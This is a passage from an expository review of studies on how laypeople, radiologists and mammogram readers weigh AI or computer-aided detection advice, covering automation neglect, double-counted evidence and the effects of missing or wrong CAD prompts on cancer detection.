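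The ranking applies to the pooled answers, and individuals varied. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately, the quasi-Bayesian model fit best for 37.7% of participants, slightly more than either of the other two. Some people seem to treat a verdict as evidence of a certain strength, while others treat it as a limit that their belief should stay within.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

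Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied advice given as probabilities instead of verdicts. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and estimate the probability of each possible finding. The advice came from CheXpert, an academic program from 2019 that uses only the X-ray to estimate probabilities for several findings. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

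Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the program and then again with it. In the last two groups, the researchers could compare each radiologist's belief about the same patient with and without the advice.

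Many chest findings have no definitive test, so the experiment used the judgments of five experienced chest specialists as its standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these specialists. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or central chest. These results held up under several other ways of setting the standard.

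CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities narrowed the gap between their estimates and the program's by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly, and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%.

The average showed little change because gains and losses offset each other. CheXpert's advice brought radiologists closer to the panel when it put the probability of a finding below 20%, but took them further away when the probability was middling. Radiologists who were unsure on their own tended to benefit, while those already confident that a finding was absent tended to do worse. More information would not reduce the average accuracy of someone who followed Bayes' rule with accurate beliefs, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

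Agarwal and colleagues fitted versions of the quasi-Bayesian model. In the one that fit best, radiologists gave their own evidence 0.88 of its full weight and the program's only 0.26. The researchers call this imbalance automation neglect.

A weight of 0.26 can still produce a large change in belief. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a finding is present, and the program gives a figure that is 100 times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. Given full weight, that evidence would raise the radiologist's estimate to 99%. With a weight of 0.26, it raises the estimate to 77%. An observer might see this 27-point rise as deference, but it is little more than half the rise that the evidence would justify if it were all new to the radiologist.

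### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting the program's advice cannot by itself explain why the advice did harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists also treated the program's probability as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read.

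This mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a particular finding. A radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, and the program then gives 30%. The program has processed the same shadow, so if it usually gives a higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who forgets this overlap raises the estimate instead, because 30% is well above 10% and looks like support for the finding.

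In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap would reverse the direction of the correct change in belief in this way. In these cases, the advice moved radiologists about 4 points further from the panel's answer, while ideal use of it would have moved them more than 8 points closer. In another 25%, ignoring the overlap neither changed the correct direction nor exaggerated the strength of the advice, and radiologists moved 9.5 points closer. In the rest, they moved about 3 points further away. These changes almost cancel out, which is consistent with the lack of an average benefit.

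The experiment gives stronger evidence for the gains and losses than for their explanation. Agarwal and colleagues assigned the advice at random, but they did not preregister their comparison of models, and they chose from a small set. Radiologists lowered their estimates when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent. This counts against one alternative explanation the researchers tested, that radiologists fear liability and so let a program raise their suspicions but never lower them. Given how the radiologists used the advice, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the program alone or an unaided radiologist should handle most X-rays.

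### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists did better with the program. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for predictors of who would gain among 140 of them, across 15 findings. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the program did not reliably predict it.

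The last result depends on avoiding errors from regression to the mean. A radiologist who misreads an X-ray through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without help, so measuring skill and improvement on the same X-rays makes weak readers seem to gain a lot. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and improvement in their data, but it was no longer significant when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another.

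The size of the program's errors mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, the advice reduced radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, the advice increased their error by 17 points, even though radiologists gave the program little weight overall. Only 371 assessments fell into this second group.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reexamined the question using all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR, the experiment's public dataset. Over the same 15 findings, the radiologists' yes-or-no answers agreed with the panel 90.09% of the time without the program and 90.61% with it. Both percentages are high partly because many of the findings are rare, so "absent" is usually correct.

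Martin considered accuracy together with calibration, which here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is 97% sure on average but right 90% of the time is not well calibrated. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured both traits on patients other than the one whose outcome was in question.

Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were less accurate gained more from the program. Each standard deviation of lower accuracy went with an extra gain of 0.69 percentage points. Among equally accurate radiologists, each standard deviation of better calibration went with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points. Considered alone, accuracy had a weaker link to the gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, and calibration had practically none. This is because the more accurate radiologists also tended to be better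 calibrated, so the two links offset each other. A less accurate radiologist makes more mistakes that the program could correct, but may not accept the corrections if unduly confident.

The link with calibration is tentative. It was no longer significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or analysed only a group of 140 radiologists meant to match the sample in Yu and colleagues' study. The link also does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use a program better.

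### How far the two groups agree

Laypeople and radiologists both moved toward the advice but still held on to their initial beliefs, even though the program was usually more accurate. Researchers who fit the quasi-Bayesian model found automation neglect in both groups. Kovach and colleagues also reanalyzed the radiologists' data and found signs of the same pattern. When CheXpert gave a probability above 66% or below 33%, radiologists changed their beliefs more if it contradicted an extreme belief and less if their belief was near the middle. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, partly because it is harder to tell whether a probability contradicts someone's belief than whether a verdict does. A probability of 35% from the program contradicts a belief of 95%, but it is unclear whether it contradicts a belief of 45%.

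The findings for radiologists and laypeople differ on double-counted evidence. The judgments of the laypeople guessing ages correlated only weakly with the program's (0.23), so there was less shared evidence for them to count twice. A quasi-Bayesian model that accounts for this overlap also fitted their answers slightly better than one that ignores it. This may partly explain why the advice made the laypeople more accurate and did little for the radiologists, though the laypeople also had more to gain, since their first answers were right much less often than the program's.

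Neither experiment gave the same people both a verdict and a probability. The laypeople saw verdicts about faces and the radiologists saw probabilities about X-rays, so any difference between the groups could come from the form of the advice, the task or the participants' training.

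## What wrong and missing prompts did to mammogram readers

CheXpert and the age-guessing program each gave a conclusion, whereas a CAD prompt only marks a spot for the reader to judge. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (2009), a review of screening technology, rules in the United States required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before seeing any prompts and barred them from dismissing a suspicious finding of their own because CAD had left it unmarked.

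A reader who kept to these rules could find more cancers with CAD but never fewer. A 2000 study cited in the review found that radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and estimated that CAD could have cut that figure by 77%. But *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a 2015 study of CAD in practice, covering 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 women, which found no benefit and a significant fall in sensitivity.

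These programs are now obsolete. The FDA approved R2 ImageChecker, the program used in the British studies below, in 1998. It analyzed scanned X-ray film, so its error rates can't be applied to current software. The studies are still useful because they show what readers do when a program fails to mark a cancer, and current programs miss cancers too.

### Why a missing prompt counts as advice

In a British trial, 50 readers judged the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, and once without. (Povyakalo and colleagues' 2013 reanalysis uses the same readings.) On average, CAD did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out why in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005). Readers missed 24.7% of cancers without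 CAD and 24.2% with it. They would have missed 14.3% if they had recalled every cancer that CAD correctly prompted, as well as every cancer they had found without it.

Part of the answer may be that CAD seldom left a mammogram without prompts. It placed none on the mammograms of 21 of the 120 healthy women (17.5%), but only three to six of the 60 women with cancer (5% to 10%). By Bayes' rule, the absence of prompts should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the odds of cancer by roughly 40% to 70%. The presence of at least one prompt should raise that estimate by only 9% to 15%, because most healthy women's mammograms had one too.

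Readers who had learned this from experience had good reason to find an unprompted mammogram reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues doubt that people could ignore such information if they tried, and think it may be wrong to ask them to. The absence of prompts even helped in the trial. When CAD placed no prompts on a healthy woman's mammogram, readers wrongly recalled her 9.7% of the time, compared with 15.5% when they read the same mammograms without CAD.

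The rules tell a reader who has already seen something suspicious to keep that first opinion. But when the researchers watched readers at work and asked them to think aloud, some treated a missing prompt as evidence against recall. Readers could also treat a prompt as evidence for recall. One said of a woman with dense breasts that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The program was designed to catch oversights, but these readers were using it as a second opinion on things they had already noticed.

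### Twenty cancers that CAD missed

The trial included only about 16 of CAD's misses, too few to show how readers cope with them. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of 60 mammograms, supplied by the program's developers. Thirty had cancer, and CAD had missed the cancer in 20 of those. It had placed no prompts on nine of the 20 and had prompted only the wrong areas on the other eleven. The researchers made the set resemble those in the trial as closely as they could, and did not tell readers that CAD would do much worse this time.

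Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial (12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician) read the set with CAD. They studied the films on a viewer, with the prompts on a paper printout. On average they recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. To check whether these cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers then showed the same films, without CAD, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

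| Mammograms | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers with a prompt on the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with prompts only elsewhere | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no prompts | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with prompts | 8% | 13% |
| 18 healthy women with no prompts | 6% | 12% |

The gap was widest for cancers with no prompts. All 20 readers with CAD missed the same two of these cancers, while six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one of them and four recalled the other.

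Six experienced readers later studied the cancers again, knowing where each one was. The researchers concluded from their answers that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. When those six were excluded, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it, and for cancers with no prompts it was 33% with CAD and 54% without. The difference was still statistically significant, but it was now based on five unprompted cancers.

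More seriously, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they decided to recruit the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The CAD group recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including those whose cancers CAD had correctly prompted, which suggests that these readers were generally less inclined to recall women. The odds of recall were 2.1 times as high without CAD as with it for correctly prompted cancers, 1.7 times as high for wrongly prompted ones and 3.2 times as high for those with no prompts. By this measure, wrong prompts did no visible additional harm, and missing prompts probably explain only part of the 25-point gap.

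Readers also brought expectations from the trial, where CAD had caught most cancers. Of the 20 readers, ten returned a questionnaire afterward. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen earlier. The experiment comes closest to a situation in which a program gets worse and nobody tells its users.

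### The same readers with and without CAD

Alberdi and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal groups by comparing each reader with themselves. They picked out the cancers in the British trial that a reader had recalled with CAD but not without it, or the reverse. When CAD had correctly prompted the cancer, the decision with CAD was right 147 times and wrong 113 times. When CAD had missed it, the decision with CAD was right 73 times and wrong 89 times. Readers thus tended to change in the direction of CAD's output, but many changes went the other way, as expected when people judge the same film twice. The harm was far smaller than in the 2004 study. Of the cancers that CAD missed, readers missed 59.4% with CAD and 57.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

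*Testing the Effect of Computer-Assisted Detection on Interpretive Performance in Screening Mammography* (Taplin, Rutter and Lehman, 2006), an American study, found a clearer loss. Patient Care Online reported the results in *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. The researchers selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 114 came from women who stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 from women who developed cancer within a year, and 113 from women who developed it in the second year. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. The figures below are for cancers that appeared within a year.

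| | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Visible masses that CAD prompted | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Visible masses that CAD did not prompt | 37.4% | 30.1% |

Correct prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD) gave the radiologists almost no benefit, but their sensitivity for masses that CAD did not mark fell by about a fifth. Their overall sensitivity barely changed. Taplin thought the radiologists might have believed CAD's interpretation over their own.

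Two-thirds of the women in this set had or would develop cancer, far more than in a clinic, so the exact figures may not apply there. But the comparison does not require two similar groups of readers, and its result is in the same direction as the 2004 study's. Even without CAD, the radiologists found the unprompted masses less than half as often as the prompted ones. The cancers that the program misses are also harder for readers to find, so a prompt is most likely to be missing when the reader is already unsure and easily swayed.

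Zheng and colleagues (2001) varied the accuracy of the prompts in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*. Radiologists read digitized mammograms without prompts and with four kinds of output. According to Poller, Zheng and colleagues, who tested a single reader with such settings, prompts marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with an average of either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. Zheng's radiologists did best when correct prompts were common and false ones rare. With less accurate prompts, they did worse and missed more abnormalities in the areas that had no prompts.

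### What readers had actually found

In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) entered 2,889 of the readers' paper reports from the British trial into a database to see how often readers had recalled a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot. The reports showed which spots each reader had marked and how suspicious the reader thought they were. The researchers concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist identified 82 separate signs of cancer on these mammograms, and CAD had correctly prompted 48 of them.

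About 13.5% of the recalls were for the wrong area. CAD did not make this mistake more common. There happened to be 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without, though only 78 involved the same reader and the same woman both times. Because of these recalls, counts of recalled women overstate how many cancers readers found, with or without CAD.

With CAD, readers became 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a correctly prompted sign of cancer as suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to do so when the sign had no correct prompt. Neither change looks like chance, and together they nearly cancel out. False prompts had a larger effect than correct ones, making readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a harmless spot as suspicious.

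These changes are a few points in size and were measured against one expert's opinion of where the cancers were. But they rule out the simplest explanation of the trial's result, that readers saw so many false prompts that they began to ignore them all.

### Written messages instead of marks

A colored mark on an image draws the eye involuntarily, which could explain why people follow prompts. Some newer programs leave the image unmarked and recommend recall or no recall. Patterson and Kunar's *The message matters* (2024) tested whether people rely less on such a message. In four experiments, 152 students searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had added. A message beside the image was right two-thirds of the time. It read "Cancer Present" in two experiments and "Cancer Likely" in the other two. For each wording, one experiment showed a message only when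 the program flagged a possible cancer, while the other also labeled the remaining images "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Overall, the students missed more cancers when the program had not flagged them, and they raised more false alarms on healthy images that it had flagged. The difference in misses was larger when every image carried a message, which suggests that an explicit all-clear sways people more than no message does. The difference was also larger when flags said "Present" rather than "Likely". But in one experiment, where "Cancer Likely" appeared on only some images, students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

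The researchers call the general pattern over-reliance, but some of it was justified. Of the 110 flagged images, 20 contained a cancer (18%), compared with ten of the 190 others (5%). Someone who knew these rates should have required more evidence before reporting a cancer on an unflagged image. Also, none of the four experiments included a condition without the program. The students may have missed fewer of the flagged cancers because the flags helped them, rather than because the lack of a flag misled them on the others.

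In earlier experiments reported in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) put red boxes on the image and varied when they appeared. Students missed 21% of the cancers when they had to answer before seeing the boxes and could then change their answer, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start. False alarms were about the same. This supports the FDA's rule that readers should look at the image alone first, but the improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Answering first made no significant difference for cancers with no box, and it raised misses from 6% to 11% for correctly boxed ones.

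The gain is doubtful. The students' second look lasted about half a second on average, too short for a fresh search, and Kunar thinks they assumed the program had spotted something they had missed. Some may have changed their answer to "present" because of a harmless spot in a misplaced box. Since they answered only "present" or "absent", the experiment would have counted that as a cancer found. The 2008 analysis found this same error in the British readers' reports.

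### Less searching, reassurance or a stricter threshold

CAD could make a reader miss an unprompted cancer in at least three ways. The reader may search less carefully, expecting CAD to catch anything they overlook. The reader may notice the cancer but take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. Or using CAD may change the reader's threshold for recall, the amount of evidence they require before calling any woman back.

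An eye-movement study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar describes, supports the first explanation. People who knew that prompts would follow looked at less of the image on their first search than people who had no CAD. Alberdi and colleagues found no sign of reduced attention in the British data, but their later analysis does not rule it out. With CAD, readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark a sign of cancer that the software had not prompted, even as a spot of low suspicion. They may have missed it, or seen it and decided it was not worth noting.

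Either less searching or reassurance could explain the American results. A radiologist who searches less will overlook more cancers of every kind, but the prompts will then draw attention to the ones that CAD has found. Sensitivity would therefore be unchanged for prompted masses and lower for unprompted ones, as Taplin and colleagues found. Reassurance would produce the same result. The best evidence for reassurance comes from direct observation, since the British researchers watched readers use missing prompts as a reason not to recall.

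A stricter recall threshold across all cases would explain why the CAD group in the 2004 study recalled fewer women of every kind. It fits the American study less well, because it should also have lowered sensitivity for prompted masses. CAD does not always make readers stricter. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), all 19 radiologists recalled more women with it. Their recall rate among women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%, and the share of cancers they identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%.

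The threshold may instead become stricter only where there is no prompt. Patterson and Kunar found that students were much less willing to report a cancer on unflagged images than on flagged ones, though their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue did not differ significantly between the two. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes another laboratory study whose researchers suspected the same thing. They gave 31 new participants a program that commented on a spot only after the participant had selected it, and found a small but significant benefit when targets were rare. A threshold that rises only without a prompt is hard to distinguish from reassurance, because in both cases the reader treats the missing prompt as evidence that there is no cancer.

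People can partly control their over-reliance on CAD, whatever causes it. In Kunar and Watson's *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), telling participants about the drawbacks of CAD made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance. The best remedy depends on the cause. A thorough first search helps a reader who would otherwise overlook the cancer, but it does little for one who finds the cancer and then dismisses it because CAD has not marked it. Eye tracking could help distinguish these cases by showing whether radiologists who miss an unprompted cancer ever looked at it, and for how long.

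## The 2013 reanalysis: who was helped and who was hindered by prompts

The British trial found no average effect of CAD, although its readers did respond to the prompts. To find out why, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues sorted the trial's decisions by reader skill and cancer difficulty in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013). They concluded that CAD had slightly helped most readers with the easier cancers but had made the best readers miss more of the difficult ones.

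### Fifty readers, 180 women and two readings

Taylor, Champness and colleagues first published the trial's results in 2004 and describe the trial in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005). British screening programs commonly have two people read each mammogram. According to Alberdi and colleagues, the trial was meant to test whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. The 50 readers were therefore a mix of 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers (staff who take X-rays, some of whom also train to read them) and five breast clinicians.

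Routine screening had caught 40 of the 60 cancers among the 180 women. The other 20 were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. A panel of radiologists had reviewed the earlier mammograms and classified these 20 cancers as misses. CAD correctly prompted 36 of the 40 cancers that screening had caught, but only nine of the 20 interval cancers.

Readers left at least a week between reading a set of films with CAD and reading it without. The researchers randomized the order separately for each reader. During training, they told the readers how often CAD usually places prompts, showed them the kinds of image on which it often goes wrong, and asked them to study the films before looking at the prompts. For each woman, the reader chose "recall", "no recall" or one of two intermediate answers that called for discussion first.

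Taylor and colleagues found no average effect of CAD and no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently. Povyakalo and colleagues dispute the second finding. Taylor and colleagues suggest that CAD failed to help because it placed too many false prompts, did poorly on subtle cancers, and could not assist with the decision itself.

### Measuring difficulty and skill

Povyakalo and colleagues define the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. A cancer that 15 of the 50 readers missed has a difficulty of 0.3. The average difficulty was 0.24, and 18 of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because all 50 readers recalled them, so CAD could not improve detection of those 18.

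To measure a reader's skill they use discriminating ability, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a discriminating ability of 0.75. A perfect reader would score 1. A reader who recalled every woman would score 0, with a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%, and so would one who recalled women at random. Without CAD, the readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

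Sensitivity alone would be a poor measure of skill, because a reader can raise it simply by recalling more women. Discriminating ability is also linked to the recall rate:

recall rate = (1 − specificity) + share of women with cancer × discriminating ability

Few screened women have cancer, so the second term is very small, and two readers with very different skill can recall almost the same number of women.

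A reader can get a high score without finding many cancers. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77% scores 0.57, and so does one with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 92%.

### Two regressions and a subtraction

Each reader judged each cancer only once with CAD and once without, which is too little data to estimate reliably how likely that reader was to recall it. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore pooled the decisions and used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from other measurements, to estimate the chance of recall for any combination of reader skill and cancer difficulty. They fitted one formula to the decisions made without CAD and another to those made with it.

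They did not fix the form of either formula in advance. A computer procedure began with a single constant and considered adding difficulty, skill, their squares and cubes, and products of the two. It kept a term only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for making the formula more complicated. The procedure settled on these formulas:

without CAD: log odds of recall = a₀ + a₁D + a₂D³ + a₃S² + a₄DS

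with CAD: log odds of recall = b₀ + b₁D + b₂DS + b₃DS²

Here D is difficulty and S is discriminating ability, each converted to log odds, and the regression estimates the a's and b's. Both formulas contain products of D and S, so how much a reader's skill affects the chance of recall depends on how difficult the cancer is. A statistical test showed no sign that either formula fitted the decisions badly.

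The impact of CAD is the difference between the two estimates:

impact = chance of recall with CAD − chance of recall without CAD

For a reader with a discriminating ability of 0.51 and a cancer that 28% of readers missed, the formulas give a 66.3% chance of recall without CAD and 75.0% with it, a gain of 8.7 percentage points. For the most discriminating reader in the trial and a cancer that half of the readers missed, the chance falls from 73.5% to 51.0% with CAD, a loss of 22.5 points. These are the largest gain and loss that the formulas give for the full set of cancers. Povyakalo and colleagues called a change significant only when the 95% confidence intervals of the two estimates did not overlap, and both changes meet that criterion.

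### Aided minus hindered

The same impact can be reached by another route. Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision about a cancer "aided" if the reader recalled the woman with CAD but not without it, and "hindered" if the reader recalled her without CAD but not with it. A reader who recalls a woman with CAD has either recalled her both times or made an aided decision. A reader who recalls her without CAD has either recalled her both times or made a hindered decision. In probabilities:

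chance of recall with CAD = chance of recall both times + chance of being aided

chance of recall without CAD = chance of recall both times + chance of being hindered

When the bottom line is subtracted from the top one, the chance of recall both times drops out:

impact = chance of being aided − chance of being hindered

Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2005 that, across the whole trial, readers were aided in 220 (7.4%) of 2,988 pairs of decisions about cancers and hindered in 202 (6.8%). Sensitivity therefore rose by only 0.6 percentage points, although readers gave different answers in 14% of the pairs.

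A decision counted as "aided" or "hindered" may not have been affected by the prompts. If a reader had an even chance of recognizing a certain kind of cancer at each reading and ignored every prompt, a quarter of the decisions would still count as aided and another quarter as hindered. Subtracting the hindered decisions from the aided ones removes this noise on average, because chance adds equally to both. The method can therefore identify the kinds of readers and cancers for which CAD helps more than it harms, but not the particular women it helped or harmed.

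As a check, Povyakalo and colleagues fitted separate regressions to the aided and the hindered decisions and subtracted one from the other. The difference showed the same pattern as their original formulas. The two methods must agree exactly on the raw counts, so the match supports the curve fitting but adds no evidence that CAD caused the differences.

### Small gains on easier cancers, large losses on difficult ones

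Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the estimated impact of CAD on a contour map, with the difficulty of the cancer on one axis and the reader's discriminating ability on the other. They estimated that CAD helped readers of middling ability with the easier cancers and hindered the most able readers. They then divided the map at an ability of 0.65, which separated six "highly discriminating" readers from the other 44, and at a difficulty of 0.5, which separated 15 difficult cancers from 45 easier ones. (CAD prompted 45 cancers correctly and 15 wrongly, but these are different groups.) Finally, they compared the readers' actual decisions across these groups. The table gives the share of cancers that readers recalled without CAD and the share that CAD correctly prompted.

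| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| 6 highly discriminating readers | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| CAD alone | 82.2% | 26.7% |

With CAD, the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The sensitivity of the six highly discriminating readers for the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7).

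The six readers thus went from recalling 0.404 of the difficult cancers to about 0.26, close to CAD's own 0.267 and a little below what the other 44 readers achieved alone. The best readers may have come down to the program's level by following it, but the similar rates don't show that they found the same cancers. CAD correctly prompted four of the 15, and the six readers could have reached a similar rate while missing some of those four and finding others that CAD had not marked.

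CAD's figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 8% to 55%. The paper reports the number of correct prompts inconsistently, as 45 when it sorts the cancers by prompt but only 41 when it sorts them by difficulty.

### Why the trial's average barely moved

Converting the percentages into decisions shows how much each group contributed. The 44 less discriminating readers made about 1,980 decisions on the easier cancers, so a rise of 0.016 means roughly 32 more cancers recalled. The six highly discriminating readers made about 90 decisions on the difficult cancers, so a fall of 0.145 means roughly 13 fewer. The net gain across these two groups is about 19, close to the 18 for the whole trial (220 aided minus 202 hindered), so the remaining decisions must have added up to almost no change.

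Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the trial's result to positive and negative effects canceling out. By this count, the losses offset only about two-fifths of the gains. The remaining gain was hard to see because it was spread over nearly 3,000 decisions, most of them about cancers that almost every reader found anyway.

CAD was harmless on average in the trial, but it could easily lower sensitivity in a clinic with a larger share of highly discriminating readers. Suppose that half of a clinic's readers were as discriminating as the six, that a quarter of the cancers were difficult, as in the trial, and that CAD had the same effects on these groups and none on anyone else. The gains would add 0.5 × 0.75 × 1.6, or 0.6 points, to the clinic's sensitivity, and the losses would subtract 0.5 × 0.25 × 14.5, or 1.8 points, for a net drop of 1.2 points.

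In another study, Taylor and colleagues tested CAD on 120 films chosen to favor it. The films included 44 cancers, each of which a reader had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD had prompted. Among 35 readers, sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The gain was larger than in the main trial, as one would expect if CAD's value depends on which cancers the readers see, but it was still modest given how the films were chosen.

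A program whose average effect is near zero could still harm some patients. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that a decision aid can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for particular groups. In the trial, the program stood to help women whose cancers most readers would have caught without it, and to harm women whose cancers most readers missed and whose best chance was to have their films read by someone unusually good.

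### Groups drawn from the same data

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and describe the line at 0.65 as an "ad hoc" separator. They placed it by looking at where the estimated losses were, then tested the groups on the same decisions that had produced those estimates. Even random data will have a region where losses look largest, and a confidence interval that ignores the search for that region will overstate the evidence for a loss. The lower end of the interval for the loss is 0.034, which is close to zero even before correcting for the search.

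Six readers is also a very small sample. Their 90 or so decisions on difficult cancers are not independent, because one reader having a bad day with CAD could affect 15 of them. Moving the cutoff slightly would change much of the group's membership, since four of the six scored between 0.65 and 0.70.

The regression formulas are least reliable where the losses are largest, although using all 50 readers seems to offer some protection. In the formula for decisions with CAD, every term that contains skill also contains D. For a cancer that exactly half of the readers missed, D is zero, so skill drops out and the formula gives every reader the same 51.0% chance of recall. In the formula for decisions without CAD, skill still counts for such a cancer, and the best reader has a 73.5% chance. The difference, 22.5 percentage points, is the largest loss for the full set of cancers. Skill may stop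 mattering for such cancers once readers use CAD, or the procedure that chose the terms may have dropped a weak effect of skill that a larger trial would have confirmed.

Povyakalo and colleagues also fitted a fuller model that kept all the terms, and its pattern was not substantially different. The choice of terms therefore probably did not create the whole effect, though the exact size of the loss remains uncertain.

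They also repeated the regressions on subsets of the cancers. The table gives the largest significant gain and loss in each subset, with the discriminating ability and difficulty at which each occurred.

| Cancers | Largest loss (points) | Ability, difficulty | Largest gain (points) | Ability, difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 22.5 | 0.76, 0.50 | 8.7 | 0.51, 0.28 |
| Correctly prompted | 42.8 | 0.76, 0.46 | 10.7 | 0.53, 0.30 |
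| Wrongly prompted | 16.0 | 0.67, 0.62 | none | |
| Interval cancers | 31.6 | 0.37, 0.92 | 26.8 | 0.37, 0.10 |
| Caught by screening | 30.3 | 0.37, 0.12 | 29.3 | 0.37, 0.70 |

Only one reader had an ability as high as 0.76, and only one as low as 0.37. The results for the weakest reader are hard to believe. CAD supposedly greatly helped this reader with an easy interval cancer and greatly hindered them with a difficult one, but did the reverse for cancers that screening had caught. The most likely explanation is that the curves bend sharply at the edge of the data, where one person's decisions determine their shape. The estimates for the strongest reader are doubtful for the same reason.

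### Could the six have been lucky?

The reanalysis classed six readers as highly discriminating based on their readings without CAD, then used those same readings as the baseline for measuring CAD's effect on them. Suppose a reader has a one-in-three chance of recalling each of the 15 difficult cancers. The reader will recall five on average, but might by luck recall seven in the session without CAD and so enter the top group. In the session with CAD, the reader will probably recall about five, and the prompts will appear to have made the reader miss two more cancers even if the reader never looked at them.

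This is regression to the mean, which Yu and colleagues guarded against in the chest X-ray experiment. The other 44 readers include those who were unlucky without CAD, and who would tend to do slightly better the next time. Luck alone could therefore produce the pattern that Povyakalo and colleagues found, a marked fall in a small top group and a slight rise among everyone else. It is hard to say how much of the effect luck explains, but the answers in this trial certainly varied from one reading to the next.

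The researchers considered this objection and reply that regression to the mean is unlikely to have influenced the results much, because discriminating ability and sensitivity without CAD were not significantly correlated. The p-value was 0.08, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about 8% of the time if there were no real one. That misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is weak evidence that no correlation exists. With 50 readers, a real correlation of moderate strength could easily give the same result.

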